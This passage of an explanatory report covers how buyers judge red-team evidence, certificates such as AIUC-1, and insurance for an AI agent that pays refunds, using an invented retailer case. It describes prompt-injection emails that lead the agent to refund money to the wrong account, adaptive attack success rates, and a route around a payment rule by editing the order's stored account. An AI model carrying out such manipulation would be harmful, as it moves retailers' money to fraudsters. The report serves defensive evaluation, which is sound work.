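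Similarly, the retailer knows from its own results that fifty emails could have cost it $10,000 before the repair, but not whether anyone would have sent them.

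## Preparing and reading the evidence given to a buyer

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical refund agent wants to sell it to a second retailer (the buyer), and the first retailer agrees to share its test results. The vendor puts together an evidence file, a set of documents that show what was tested, how, when and with what result. The buyer saw none of the testing, so the file needs enough detail for the buyer to check the vendor's claims.

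### What the file should contain

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives an example of an evidence package for high-risk uses of AI. The package covers the system and its approved operating envelope, prohibited uses, component versions, test methods and conditions, acceptance criteria, results, repairs and retests. It also lists any exceptions and their expiry dates.

AIUC had in mind the records a bank keeps about its own deployments. A vendor selling to a buyer who doesn't know it also needs to report details such as the judge's error rates, which Chouldechova and colleagues want reported separately for each system tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds disclosure of funding, conflicts of interest and any special access that an outsider repeating the work wouldn't have.

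| Item | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| Tested configuration: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, limits | To compare the tested agent with the one on offer |
| Dates of the test and of later material changes | To see whether the results still apply |
| The attacker's knowledge, access and budget | A failed attack means little if the attacker had one try and no feedback |
| Number of attempts, and what counted as one | A percentage is hard to interpret without them |
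| The judge and its error rates | A judge that misses successes makes the agent look more secure |
| Results by goal | An average can hide a severe failure |
| Results for honest requests | An agent that refuses everyone would pass every attack test |
| Open findings, with their severity | The buyer would be taking on these weaknesses |
| Repairs and retests | To see whether anyone attacked the repaired version |
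| Limits of the test | To know what nobody tried |
| Who did the test, who paid, and who chose the results | To judge whether anyone had a reason to look less hard |

The file should also explain how people checked the judge's verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends this step for other kinds of automated test in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

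Some of the best evidence for a repair comes from configurations and logs rather than test results. AIUC, whose own example is an unauthorized refund, asks for the configuration that restricts the agent's tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls, as well as an independent test. For the wrong-account refund, the vendor could include the payment tool's rule and a log entry that shows the tool rejecting a mismatched account.

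A buyer who asks for all this may be asking for more than model developers publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That review was preliminary, but any tester who calculated a percentage already has both numbers and can report them without extra work.

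### What "independently tested" can mean

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of advanced models, describes three uses of outside assessors. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or examining whether the results support the conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods, which can include its own attacks. In supplementation, the assessor provides the developer with expertise or staff.

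A vendor could describe any of these three arrangements as independent testing. If a consultancy reruns 50 attacks from the vendor's library and gets the same results, the buyer learns that the vendor counted correctly, but the library may be full of weak attacks. If the consultancy writes its own attack emails, the buyer learns whether the agent can resist someone the vendor didn't train. If a fraud specialist joins the vendor's team for a week, the test probably improves, but nobody outside the team has checked the vendor's conclusions.

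The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a document review shows a system's intended design but may miss how it actually operates, while the value of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill. The Forum was writing about extreme risks from advanced models, which few outsiders are qualified to test for. Far more people know how to test an agent for refund fraud, so a buyer can reasonably expect a robustness assessment.

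In the invented case, the first retailer's team wrote its own attacks and had good reason to test thoroughly because the retailer's own money was at stake. But the vendor decides which customers' tests to pass on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about unreported evaluations. The buyer can ask the vendor to list every red-team test of the agent in the past year, including those it can't share.

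### What the vendor can disclose without helping attackers

Most of the file would be of little use to a fraudster. Knowing that a team made 1,500 attempts in March, or that its judge misses one successful attack in ten, doesn't help anyone write a more effective malicious email. The parts that would help an attacker are the text of working attacks, details of unrepaired weaknesses, and the thresholds that trigger an alarm. Publishing an attack can be dangerous even after the weakness is repaired, if other customers still use the old version.

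Vendors may also want to hide how their defenses work. This is a weaker reason for secrecy because hiding a defense did little to stop the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues.

When a vendor withholds evidence, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends stating what is missing, why, how to get access, and under what condition the vendor would reconsider. For the refund agent, the vendor might write that it left out the two wrong-account emails because some customers haven't installed the fix, that a buyer's testers may read them at the vendor's office, and that it will release them once every customer has updated.

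An independent third party can also read the sensitive parts on the buyer's behalf. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends giving such a party the omitted details and publishing its statement. A testing company could fill this role for a refund agent.

The vendor has four main ways to show its evidence:

| Form | What the buyer can check | What the buyer has to trust | What an attacker could gain |
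|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Dates, counts and repaired weaknesses, if the vendor includes them | Everything the vendor left out | Little, if it omits open findings |
| Report under a confidentiality agreement | The whole file, including open findings | That the records are complete and genuine | The open findings, if someone leaks the report |
| Live dashboard | Whether testing continues and how results change | The counting rules and the choice of agent tested | Current weaknesses, if someone steals a login |
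| Direct access for the buyer's testers | How the agent responds to their own attacks | Whatever they have no time to try | New working attacks, if the testers are careless |

A public summary is enough to decide which vendors to call. Before buying an agent that can pay out money, the buyer needs the confidential report, under terms that let it share the report with its own security advisers. Direct access to the agent gives the strongest evidence because the buyer can run its own tests, using the report to decide where to start.

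A dashboard is more useful after the purchase, and the buyer should find out who can edit it. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report*, the manual for a commercial testing tool, explains that users can correct the judge's verdict on an attack and then recalculate the scores. This feature is sensible because judges make mistakes, but a vendor could also use it to mark successful attacks as failed. The tool's downloadable reports record the original verdict, the correction, who made it and when, so a buyer should ask for the download instead of a screenshot.

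### Two reports on the same testing

Both of these reports are invented. The vendor's public summary is short:

> Our refund agent blocked 99% of attacks in expert red-team testing across 30 threat scenarios. Testing is continuous, and we have fixed every critical finding.

The vendor also offers a fuller report, dated June 8, under a confidentiality agreement:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested agent | The first retailer's staging copy, with the exact model version; $200 limit per refund, no daily limit |
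| Main test | March 9 to 13 |
| Attacker | A customer with one genuine order who knows the agent's instructions and tool names; for the altered tool description, an attacker at a supplier |
| Fixed library | 300 attacks run five times each: 15 successes in 1,500 attempts (1.0%) |
| Library results by goal | Refund to the wrong account 9 of 50; the agent's instructions 3 of 50; refund without a check 2 of 50; staff approval on false grounds 1 of 50; each of the other 26 goals 0 of 50 |
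| Adaptive attacker | 25 attempts per goal, with up to 40 revisions each: refund to the wrong account 21; staff approval on false grounds 4; another customer's data 0; customer data sent to an outsider 0 |
| Human testers | Two people for five days; they achieved a refund without a check and a false summary for staff |
| Judge | Caught 45 of 50 known successes and cleared 196 of 200 known failures; people read every library attempt it flagged and every adaptive success |
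| Honest requests | 47 of 50 completed, 2 wrongly refused, 1 timed out |
| Repair and retest | Since March 27 the payment tool pays only the original account; in 25 new adaptive attempts the agent requested a wrong payment 20 times, and the tool refused all 20 |
| Open findings | False summaries for staff (high); refund without a check (medium, repair due July 1); disclosure of instructions (low, accepted) |
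| Changes since | New model version on June 1; short suite passed; full test due June 15 |
| Limits | English emails only; no test of memory over more than two exchanges |
| Testers and funding | The first retailer's red team, at the first retailer's expense; the vendor wrote this report |

The vendor got 99% by subtracting the library's 1.0% success rate from 100%. It left out the adaptive attacker, which succeeded in 25 of 100 attempts. The same subtraction would have given 75% for the adaptive attacker, or 16% for that attacker's attempts at the wrong-account refund.

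"Blocked" is also too strong a word for the other 1,485 library attempts, since some of them probably failed only because the attack didn't suit this agent.

### Reading the file in order

#### Is this the agent we will use?

The buyer compares the tested configuration with the one it plans to deploy, and finds that its own payment tool would replace the vendor's. This would remove the most important protection. In the retest, the attack still worked on the model in 20 of 25 attempts, and only the vendor's payment tool prevented a loss. The buyer can keep the vendor's tool or build the same rule into its own, but it can't rely on the retest if it does neither.

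The public summary says only "our refund agent", which could mean any version connected to any payment system.

#### Is the test recent?

The vendor replaced the model a week before it wrote the fuller report, so most of the March results describe a model that the buyer won't be using. AIUC suggests giving each system a current status, such as approved, restricted or due for reassessment, and this agent would be due for reassessment.

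The short suite has passed, but it would probably miss a new weakness. The evidence for the payment rule is more reliable, because the rule doesn't depend on the model.

#### Did the attacker adapt?

The library achieved the wrong-account refund in 18% of attempts, and the adaptive attacker did so in 84%. The adaptive attacker's rate is the better guide to how often a determined fraudster would succeed.

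An adaptive attacker may fail because it is a poor attacker. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the testers' available resources among the things an assessment should disclose. Kaur also recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same attack procedure on a system known to have the weakness.

In one of her illustrations, an attack campaign beats a vulnerable system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the campaign beat the acceptable system 85% of the time, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5, because the campaign would usually beat either kind of system.

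The same attacker had beaten the unrepaired refund agent in 21 of 25 attempts, which serves as a control for the retest. The attacker's failure to get any money in the retest is therefore good evidence that the payment rule made the difference. The zero success counts for the two customer-data goals are weaker evidence, because the file doesn't show that this attacker can extract customer data from any agent.

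#### What did the testers count?

Each adaptive attempt in the retest could include up to 40 revisions, so the vendor might have sent as many as 1,000 emails. It could then advertise "none of 1,000 attacks succeeded". Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign is one trial however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the last. No successes in 1,000 independent trials would put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.3%, while none in 25 puts it at about 11%.

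A commercial tool's counting rule can also change the library's result. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a tool that runs each attack several times and counts one success if any run succeeds. Under that rule, 5 to 8 of the 300 attacks on the refund agent succeeded, depending on how many different attacks caused the six successes outside the wrong-account goal. The success rate would be 1.7% to 2.7% instead of 1.0%.

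Even an exact count can measure the wrong thing. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't tell how often a user would have seen a harmful response.

#### What is still open?

The vendor's claim to have fixed "every critical finding" is true only because the first retailer gave just one failure its highest severity rating. The adaptive attacker still produced a false summary in 4 of its 25 attempts, so the buyer's staff should rely on the order records, not the summaries, when they approve large refunds.

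The buyer should also apply its own severity ratings. A refund without a check was a medium problem for the first retailer, but it might be a serious one for a shop whose typical order costs $190. The buyer should also check whether the limits of the testing affect its own customers. For example, nobody has tested the agent on emails in Spanish, which matters if some of the buyer's customers write in Spanish.

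### What the buyer can conclude from each report

The buyer can conclude from the public summary that someone tested a version of the agent and that some attacks worked. But the buyer can't tell whether the 1% of attacks that succeeded revealed a harmless instruction or emptied an account, so the summary is useful mainly as a reason to ask for the file.

The fuller report looks worse but gives the buyer a much better reason to continue. It shows that the model is easy to trick, that a rule in the payment tool prevents the most expensive result, and that this protection will disappear if the buyer replaces the tool without copying the rule. The sensible decision is to wait for the June 15 results before signing. The report can't give the buyer its own success rate, because the buyer's customers, permissions and payment system will be different.

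A buyer who chose a vendor only by the highest percentage would penalize this vendor for its honesty. If one vendor's report is less detailed than another's, a fair buyer would ask that vendor for the missing figures before comparing the two.

### Signs of weak evidence

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide to choosing a red-teaming provider, but its warning signs are also useful for judging the tests in an evidence file. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, these signs include claims of complete coverage, stock attack libraries presented as original work, scores that outsiders cannot reproduce, and tests that check only what a model writes and ignore its tool calls.

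Several other signs are easy to spot:

- **A zero rate with no number of attempts.** The vendor might have made five attempts or five thousand, and five would be far too few to rule out a true rate of 1%.
- **A list of attack categories in place of results.** Testing for 50 types of vulnerability tells the buyer nothing about how many the testers found.
- **No failures at all.** A file with no successful attacks, open findings or near misses may describe a very secure agent, but a weak attacker or a judge that misses successes would produce the same file.
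- **A judge that nobody checked.** OWASP's guide expects a person to verify severe findings.
- **A refusal to give counts for security reasons.** A vendor can protect its attack emails and still reveal how many it sent.

One of these signs alone is a reason to question the vendor rather than reject the evidence, since small vendors often keep poor records of decent tests. A vendor that ran the test properly can usually find the number of attempts within a day.

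## Judging certificates and insurance based on testing

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical refund agent adds a certificate and an insurance policy to its evidence file. The certificate is under AIUC-1, the standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025, and the policy covers certain losses the agent causes. Both could save the buyer some work, because people outside the vendor have already assessed the agent. But the buyer still has to find out what those people assessed and what they stood to gain.

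### What AIUC-1 requires

The release of July 15, 2026, which AIUC attached to its response to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example that matters for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent leaks of personal data |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test for prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Test significant changes before deployment |
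| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), tool calls, and any other high-risk outputs on the vendor's risk list. The buyer should check whether that list included a refund to the wrong account, although the tool-call test should also look for unauthorized payments.

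None of the six requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. AIUC may use its own pass mark, but the standard doesn't include one. A buyer therefore can't tell from the certificate alone how often attackers fooled the agent.

Some useful controls are also optional. The standard recommends caps on transactions, so an auditor should notice that the refund agent has no daily limit. But human approval for sensitive tools is only a supplemental control, and vendors can leave out the requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review. Microsoft's red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control, so a buyer that relies on approval needs separate evidence that it works.

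### Who runs the tests

According to AIUC's filing, outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to join the program, describes the same division of work. The "third party" that attacks the agent is therefore independent of the vendor, but it also decides whether to certify the agent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), an article by a company that sells AI security testing, contradicts the filing by saying that the accredited auditor is responsible for performing the tests.

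Accounts of the number of tests differ too. UiPath, which sells automation software, says its products went through more than 2,000 scenarios. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 for the certification, and Schellman says only "thousands". The standard's testing requirements don't specify a number, so the count may depend on the agent and the date.

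More scenarios don't necessarily make a better test. According to Mindgard, the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same kinds of attack. UiPath didn't state in its announcement how many of its 2,000 scenarios ended in a successful attack, which would be more useful to a buyer than the total.

### What happens between annual audits

The AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to Mindgard, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

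Even that evidence can be out of date. Suppose AIUC tested the hypothetical refund agent on May 28 and the vendor replaced its model on June 1. Under the standard, the vendor should approve the new model and test it internally, but the next outside test might not happen until late August. For almost three months, the buyer would have a valid certificate but no outside test of the model it was using.

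The standard also changes every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. A buyer comparing two certificates should check which revision each vendor had to meet.

Mindgard says that failing a retest puts an agent's certification at risk, and that AIUC has not published a procedure for repairs or a grace period. The buyer should ask the vendor how long it would have to fix the problem, whether the certificate would remain valid in the meantime, and whether anyone would tell customers.

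Failures before the first certificate may be even harder to see. Sensiba, another accredited audit firm, says its clients work with the auditor throughout the process to identify gaps and demonstrate compliance. Fixing those gaps makes the agent safer, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the agent passed easily or needed several repairs.

### Which companies hold a certificate

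The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to be certified under AIUC-1, according to Mindgard. UiPath and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, followed. In November, the financial software company BlackLine announced its own certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows AIUC-1 for a sales-coaching platform, so buyers may be able to check some claims in a public registry.

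Articles about AIUC-1 also mention Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, but mainly as contributors to the standard. Contributing doesn't mean that AIUC has certified their agents.

Some certified companies have other ties to the program. UiPath helped shape the standard, and Fieldguide makes a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. Buyers should know about these ties before treating the certificates as fully independent, though the ties don't show that the tests were lenient.

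### One company in several roles

Zeltser has two objections that also apply to older certificates. The first is that the vendor chooses what to certify. He says AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide which agent, tools and data flows to include. In its filing, AIUC proposes a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and distinguishes an agent from the larger system around it, which includes the agent's tools and permissions. That distinction would help a buyer only if the certificate described the larger system in enough detail.

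The buyer in the invented example plans to replace the vendor's payment tool, which contains the rule that stops refunds to the wrong account. A certificate for the original agent would provide little evidence about the modified one. AIUC itself warns financial institutions that a provider's certificates don't show that a particular use of AI is properly configured.

Zeltser's second objection is that the vendor also chooses the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, so a strict one could lose clients to a firm that promises a quick and easy audit. Schellman, for example, audited UiPath for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, another AI certificate. Using one firm for both is common and isn't evidence that Schellman was lenient. The choice of auditor matters less for the attack results, because AIUC runs those tests whichever auditor the vendor hires.

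AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. The most serious objection to this arrangement comes from the security researcher Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser summarizes. Korman believes it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

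AIUC can gain from certifying more agents, and a strict test could drive customers away. It also accredits the firms that check part of its clients' evidence. Sensiba, one such firm, received full accreditation after an audit that AIUC observed (Sensiba, 2026). By contrast, an outside accreditation body oversees Schellman's work as an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

A single company running the technical tests could apply the same methods to every vendor. If vendors could each hire their own tester, some would look for the weakest one, and their results would be hard to compare. AIUC could keep the advantage of a single tester without the conflict by letting an independent body review its tests and its decisions about who passes.

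The October 2026 partnership between AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, may add some outside oversight. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, an established report on a company's controls (*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). But according to Sensiba's November announcement, AIUC is still the accrediting body and still conducts the technical evaluations, so the main conflict appears to remain.

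### Would losses make AIUC stricter?

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance could align companies' incentives where regulation is hard to get right and voluntary commitments are weak.

The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, media reports indicate that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the coverage, sets the price and earns a commission, while a partner issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC may also earn a contingent commission, paid if claims stay low. These details are worth confirming because Mindgard is mistaken about who runs the tests, although TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*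 (2026) also says that traditional insurers back the policy.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC sells insurance for $1 million in premiums, earns a 20% commission and can earn another 5% if claims are low. If claims reach $3 million, the insurer loses $2.2 million after paying the commission. AIUC keeps its $200,000 commission and misses only the $50,000 bonus.

After large losses, the insurer might end its partnership with AIUC, and other insurers might refuse to take its place. That risk could be a stronger incentive than the bonus, but it works slowly, since AIUC can collect commissions for years before a serious loss shows that its tests were too easy.

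The incentive is even weaker for certified agents without insurance. Mindgard explains that companies may buy a policy after certification, so the two are separate products. If a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer, but there is no insurance claim to reduce its commission.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a stronger version of the case for insurance, proposing that developers of advanced AI be required to buy liability insurance so that insurers put their own capital behind the risk assessments. In AIUC's arrangement, the partner insurer's capital is at stake, so a buyer should give the policy more weight if that insurer examined the tests itself than if it accepted AIUC's verdict.

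### What other certificates show

A vendor may offer a different certificate, or several. The table compares what each can tell a buyer about an agent's resistance to attack:

| Certificate or framework | What it covers | Evidence about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its controls | Direct tests every quarter, but no published pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | Usually indirect, such as a process for assessing risks |
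| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls, such as access and monitoring | Little that is specific to agents, unless the auditor examined extra controls |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | Security controls for an AI system | Whether controls are in place, which may include a testing program |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls | A broad list of controls for AI providers | Whether the provider has procedures and records for testing |

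Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* shows how broad an ISO certificate can be. Its sample scope statement covers the management system for an entire AI platform, including how the company deploys, monitors and improves its models. A company whose agent is often fooled by attackers could still meet the standard if it had a sound process for finding and handling the problem.

If the refund agent's vendor stores customer records, a SOC 2 report can help the buyer check who has access to them. This kind of security matters for agents too, since the breach of McKinsey's assistant began with an ordinary database flaw. But Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks in AIUC-1, such as prompt injection.

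HITRUST, best known for security certificates in US health care, uses outside assessors and reviews their work before certifying a system. This gives a buyer more confidence than a vendor's own checklist, but the buyer still can't tell from a list of working controls how often an adaptive attacker gets past them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* asks auditors to determine whether technical audits, such as red-teaming, are formalized. An auditor could answer yes for a company that runs a weak attack library every month. The Alliance's guidelines for application providers similarly tell auditors to inspect testing records and look for existing certificates. These checks can help show that tests took place, but the buyer needs the results to know how well the agent performed in them.

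AIUC-1 comes closest to the evidence a buyer of agents needs, because testers attack the product. But vendors can meet some requirements with documents. For example, AIUC-1's two requirements on society let the vendor "implement or document" safeguards against misuse. Zeltser recommends checking for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, since it covers the management around the agent. For the refund agent, a smaller vendor with no certificates but a detailed, recent red-team report could offer better evidence about payments than a vendor with all five certificates but no test results.

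### What the law recognizes

AIUC-1 is voluntary, and Mindgard notes that it does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against certain attacks on AI. Red-team results could help a provider show that it meets this requirement, but they don't automatically prove it.

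A provider that follows an officially recognized European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. AIUC-1 is a private standard and doesn't have that status. Many high-risk systems don't need an outside certificate, because the law lets their providers assess compliance internally.

Where the Act does require a certificate, an approved body called a notified body issues it. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, the certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. This is much longer than AIUC-1's 12 months, so a legally valid certificate could rest on much older tests. But if a system no longer meets the requirements, under Article 44 the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline.

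The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, since the high-risk uses it lists don't include ordinary retail refunds. An agent that screened job applicants for the same retailer probably would be. So the buyer has to consider what the agent does before deciding whether a certificate has any legal role.

California's AB 1405, first introduced in 2025, concerns a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register can help a buyer identify an auditor and find out where to complain, but the buyer can't tell from it whether the auditor used strong attacks. A test by AIUC also doesn't gain extra legal weight just because the vendor's auditor is registered.

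Voluntary tests may still matter in a lawsuit. A retailer could use its test records to argue that it took reasonable care before giving an agent access to payments. The same records could count against the retailer if they showed it knew about a serious weakness and did not fix it.

### Setting a price without many past claims

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, but few companies have used agents for long. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, Rajiv Dattani and David Meyer of AIUC discuss why historical losses are a poor guide to AI risks and why some insurers have begun to exclude them. Test results can fill part of this gap:

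expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

Red-teaming mainly helps with the second number. For the invented refund agent, suppose an insurer expects 500 attempts a year at the wrong-account refund, each worth $200 if it succeeds. The estimate depends on which test the insurer uses:

| Test evidence | Success rate | Estimated yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library, before the repair | 18% | $18,000 |
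| Adaptive attacker, before the repair | 84% | $84,000 |
| Adaptive attacker, after the repair | 0 of 25, with an upper limit of about 11% | Up to about $11,000 |

An insurer that relied on the fixed library could charge far too little if most attackers adapt. For the repaired agent, the insurer can check the payment tool's rule directly and then concentrate on ways around it, such as changing the account in the original order.

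The number of attempts is mostly a guess. If someone posted a working attack online, 500 attempts could become 5,000, and every estimate in the table would rise tenfold. A red-team test can't predict when this will happen.

Many customers could also suffer the same loss at once. Insurance works best when most customers have no claim in a given year, so that their premiums can pay for the few who do. If a hundred retailers use the same refund agent, one new attack could affect all of them in a week. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and authorities track how many organizations share a model, platform or data source. An insurer needs the same information, because one vendor's failure could lead to claims on a hundred separate policies.

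### What a policy covers and what it tells a buyer

TBPN Digest says the ElevenLabs policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations. InsurTech Insights describes it more broadly, as covering the actions of ElevenLabs' agents when customers deploy them.

The difference could decide whether the policy covers a refund to a fraudster. An agent that pays the wrong account may have followed an instruction in an email without leaking data or making a false statement. That loss might fall under the broader description but not the narrower one, and only the policy's wording can settle the question.

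The retailer's other insurance may not help either. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An insurer that uses one may refuse a claim it would otherwise have considered. It can also be unclear whether crime insurance covers money that an employee was tricked into sending voluntarily, and a payment by a tricked agent raises a similar question.

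The buyer also needs to know whose loss the policy covers and what its limit is. If the vendor bought it to pay for claims against itself, the buyer may first have to show that the vendor is legally responsible. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 million a year in total for a vendor with 400 customers. If one attack hits all of them equally, each gets at most $12,500, only a little more than the $10,000 that fifty malicious emails could have cost the first retailer.

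*AIUC-1*, a glossary entry by the vendor Fini, describes the standard as "backed by insurance" and says that an agent's conformance carries a financial guarantee. This is misleading if an agent's vendor has a certificate but no policy. Even when there is a policy, it commits the insurer to pay for certain losses but doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist attacks.

An insurance policy shows that an insurer was willing to accept some of an agent's risk at a particular price. It is stronger evidence that the agent works well if the insurer studied the agent's tests, the limit is high and the policy covers prompt injection. A cheap policy with a low limit and broad exclusions is very weak evidence, because the insurer may have sold it either expecting the agent to work well or expecting to pay for very few of its failures.

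## Testing before purchase and writing the results into the contract

A certificate or an insurance policy can't show the buyer of the hypothetical refund agent how the agent will behave with the buyer's own orders, permissions and payment tool. The buyer has to test that before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale and has a reason to agree to useful terms. Its purchasing team can work in six steps:

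1. Sort the purchase by the harm the agent could do.
2. Send the vendor questions suited to that level.
3. Run a pilot with the buyer's own data and permissions.
4. Attack the agent during the pilot.
5. Decide, and record any conditions.
6. Keep checking after signature.

Some of the most detailed public guidance is for banks. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, one of which covers outside suppliers. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) explains that the practices aren't binding but will probably influence bank supervisors. The final version, published on October 15, has stronger recommendations on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Retailers can borrow from this guidance, although it doesn't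 apply to them.

### Questions that match the possible harm

The buyer should set the level by the most harmful thing the agent's permissions allow, even if the agent will rarely do it.

| Level | Example | What to ask for | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts replies for staff to send | The model's name, how the vendor uses the buyer's data, and a list of any actions the agent can take | An afternoon of attack emails written by staff |
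| Medium | Reads customer records, or makes changes that staff can undo | Also recent red-team results by goal, open findings and the vendor's policy on changes | A staging copy, with a fixed attack library and permission checks |
| High | Pays out money, or does something hard to reverse | The full evidence file | A pilot with adaptive attacks, human testers and direct checks of the payment rules |

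The refund agent belongs in the top level. According to the FSB, some large banks already request standardized disclosures, often called "AI Cards", in proportion to the risk.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies use, has drafted its own contract clause for AI systems. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let agencies request documents on how an AI system makes decisions, its known limitations and its performance. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives April 3, 2026, as the deadline for comments on the draft.

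The draft covers existing commercial documents, so a vendor that had never counted its failed tests might have nothing to hand over. It also doesn't name red-team results, although a catch-all covers other information needed to evaluate risk. A retailer has less bargaining power than the US government and should name exactly what it wants. For the refund agent, it could ask:

- Which actions can the agent take without a person, and which system enforces each limit?
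- On the current version, how many attempts did testers make at each attacker goal, and how many succeeded?
- Which findings are still open?
- Who can change the model, instructions or tools, and how will we find out?
- May we attack a copy connected to our own payment system?

Some vendors will refuse to answer a buyer's questions or won't know the answers. UK Finance, which represents British banks, asked the FSB to say more directly that firms' ability to manage AI risks depends on getting enough information from providers. The FSB suggests that firms compensate for missing information by testing more before deployment, starting with low-risk work, increasing human oversight, or getting a warranty or indemnity from the vendor. If none of these reduces the risk enough, the firm can decide not to buy. For an agent that pays refunds, testing and closer oversight are more useful than a warranty,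 which can only help after the money has gone.

### A pilot with the buyer's own permissions

The buyer has enough reason to continue after the vendor's full test of its new model, due on June 15. In this invented result, the agent requested a payment to the wrong account in 17 of 25 adaptive attempts, and the vendor's payment tool blocked all 17. But the buyer wants to use its own payment tool, so the buyer copies the account rule into that tool and runs a four-week pilot in July.

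For the first two weeks, the agent works in a staging copy with the permissions it would have in production. The buyer feeds it old customer emails with names and addresses replaced, including some in Spanish, a language the vendor has never tested. For the next two weeks, the agent reads live email but can only propose refunds, which staff check and pay. This lets the buyer measure how much work the agent saves before letting it issue refunds. In a similar example from the FSB, an institution bars its agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to convince it to exceed its limits.

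The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits. It also calls for regular red-teaming against scenarios specific to the customer's applications and business.

In the invented pilot, for example, an adaptive attacker gets money from the buyer's staging copy in 2 of 25 attempts at the wrong-account refund, even though the vendor's payment tool had refused every such payment. Both times, the agent first changes the account stored on the order, then "refunds" the purchase to that account, which the payment rule allows as written. The agent can do this because the buyer's order system lets it edit orders, whereas the first retailer's agent could only look them up.

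The buyer removes the agent's editing permission and has staff handle all changes to payment details. An engineer logs in with the agent's credentials and confirms that the order system refuses the edit. The attacker then makes 25 new attempts, and none succeeds.

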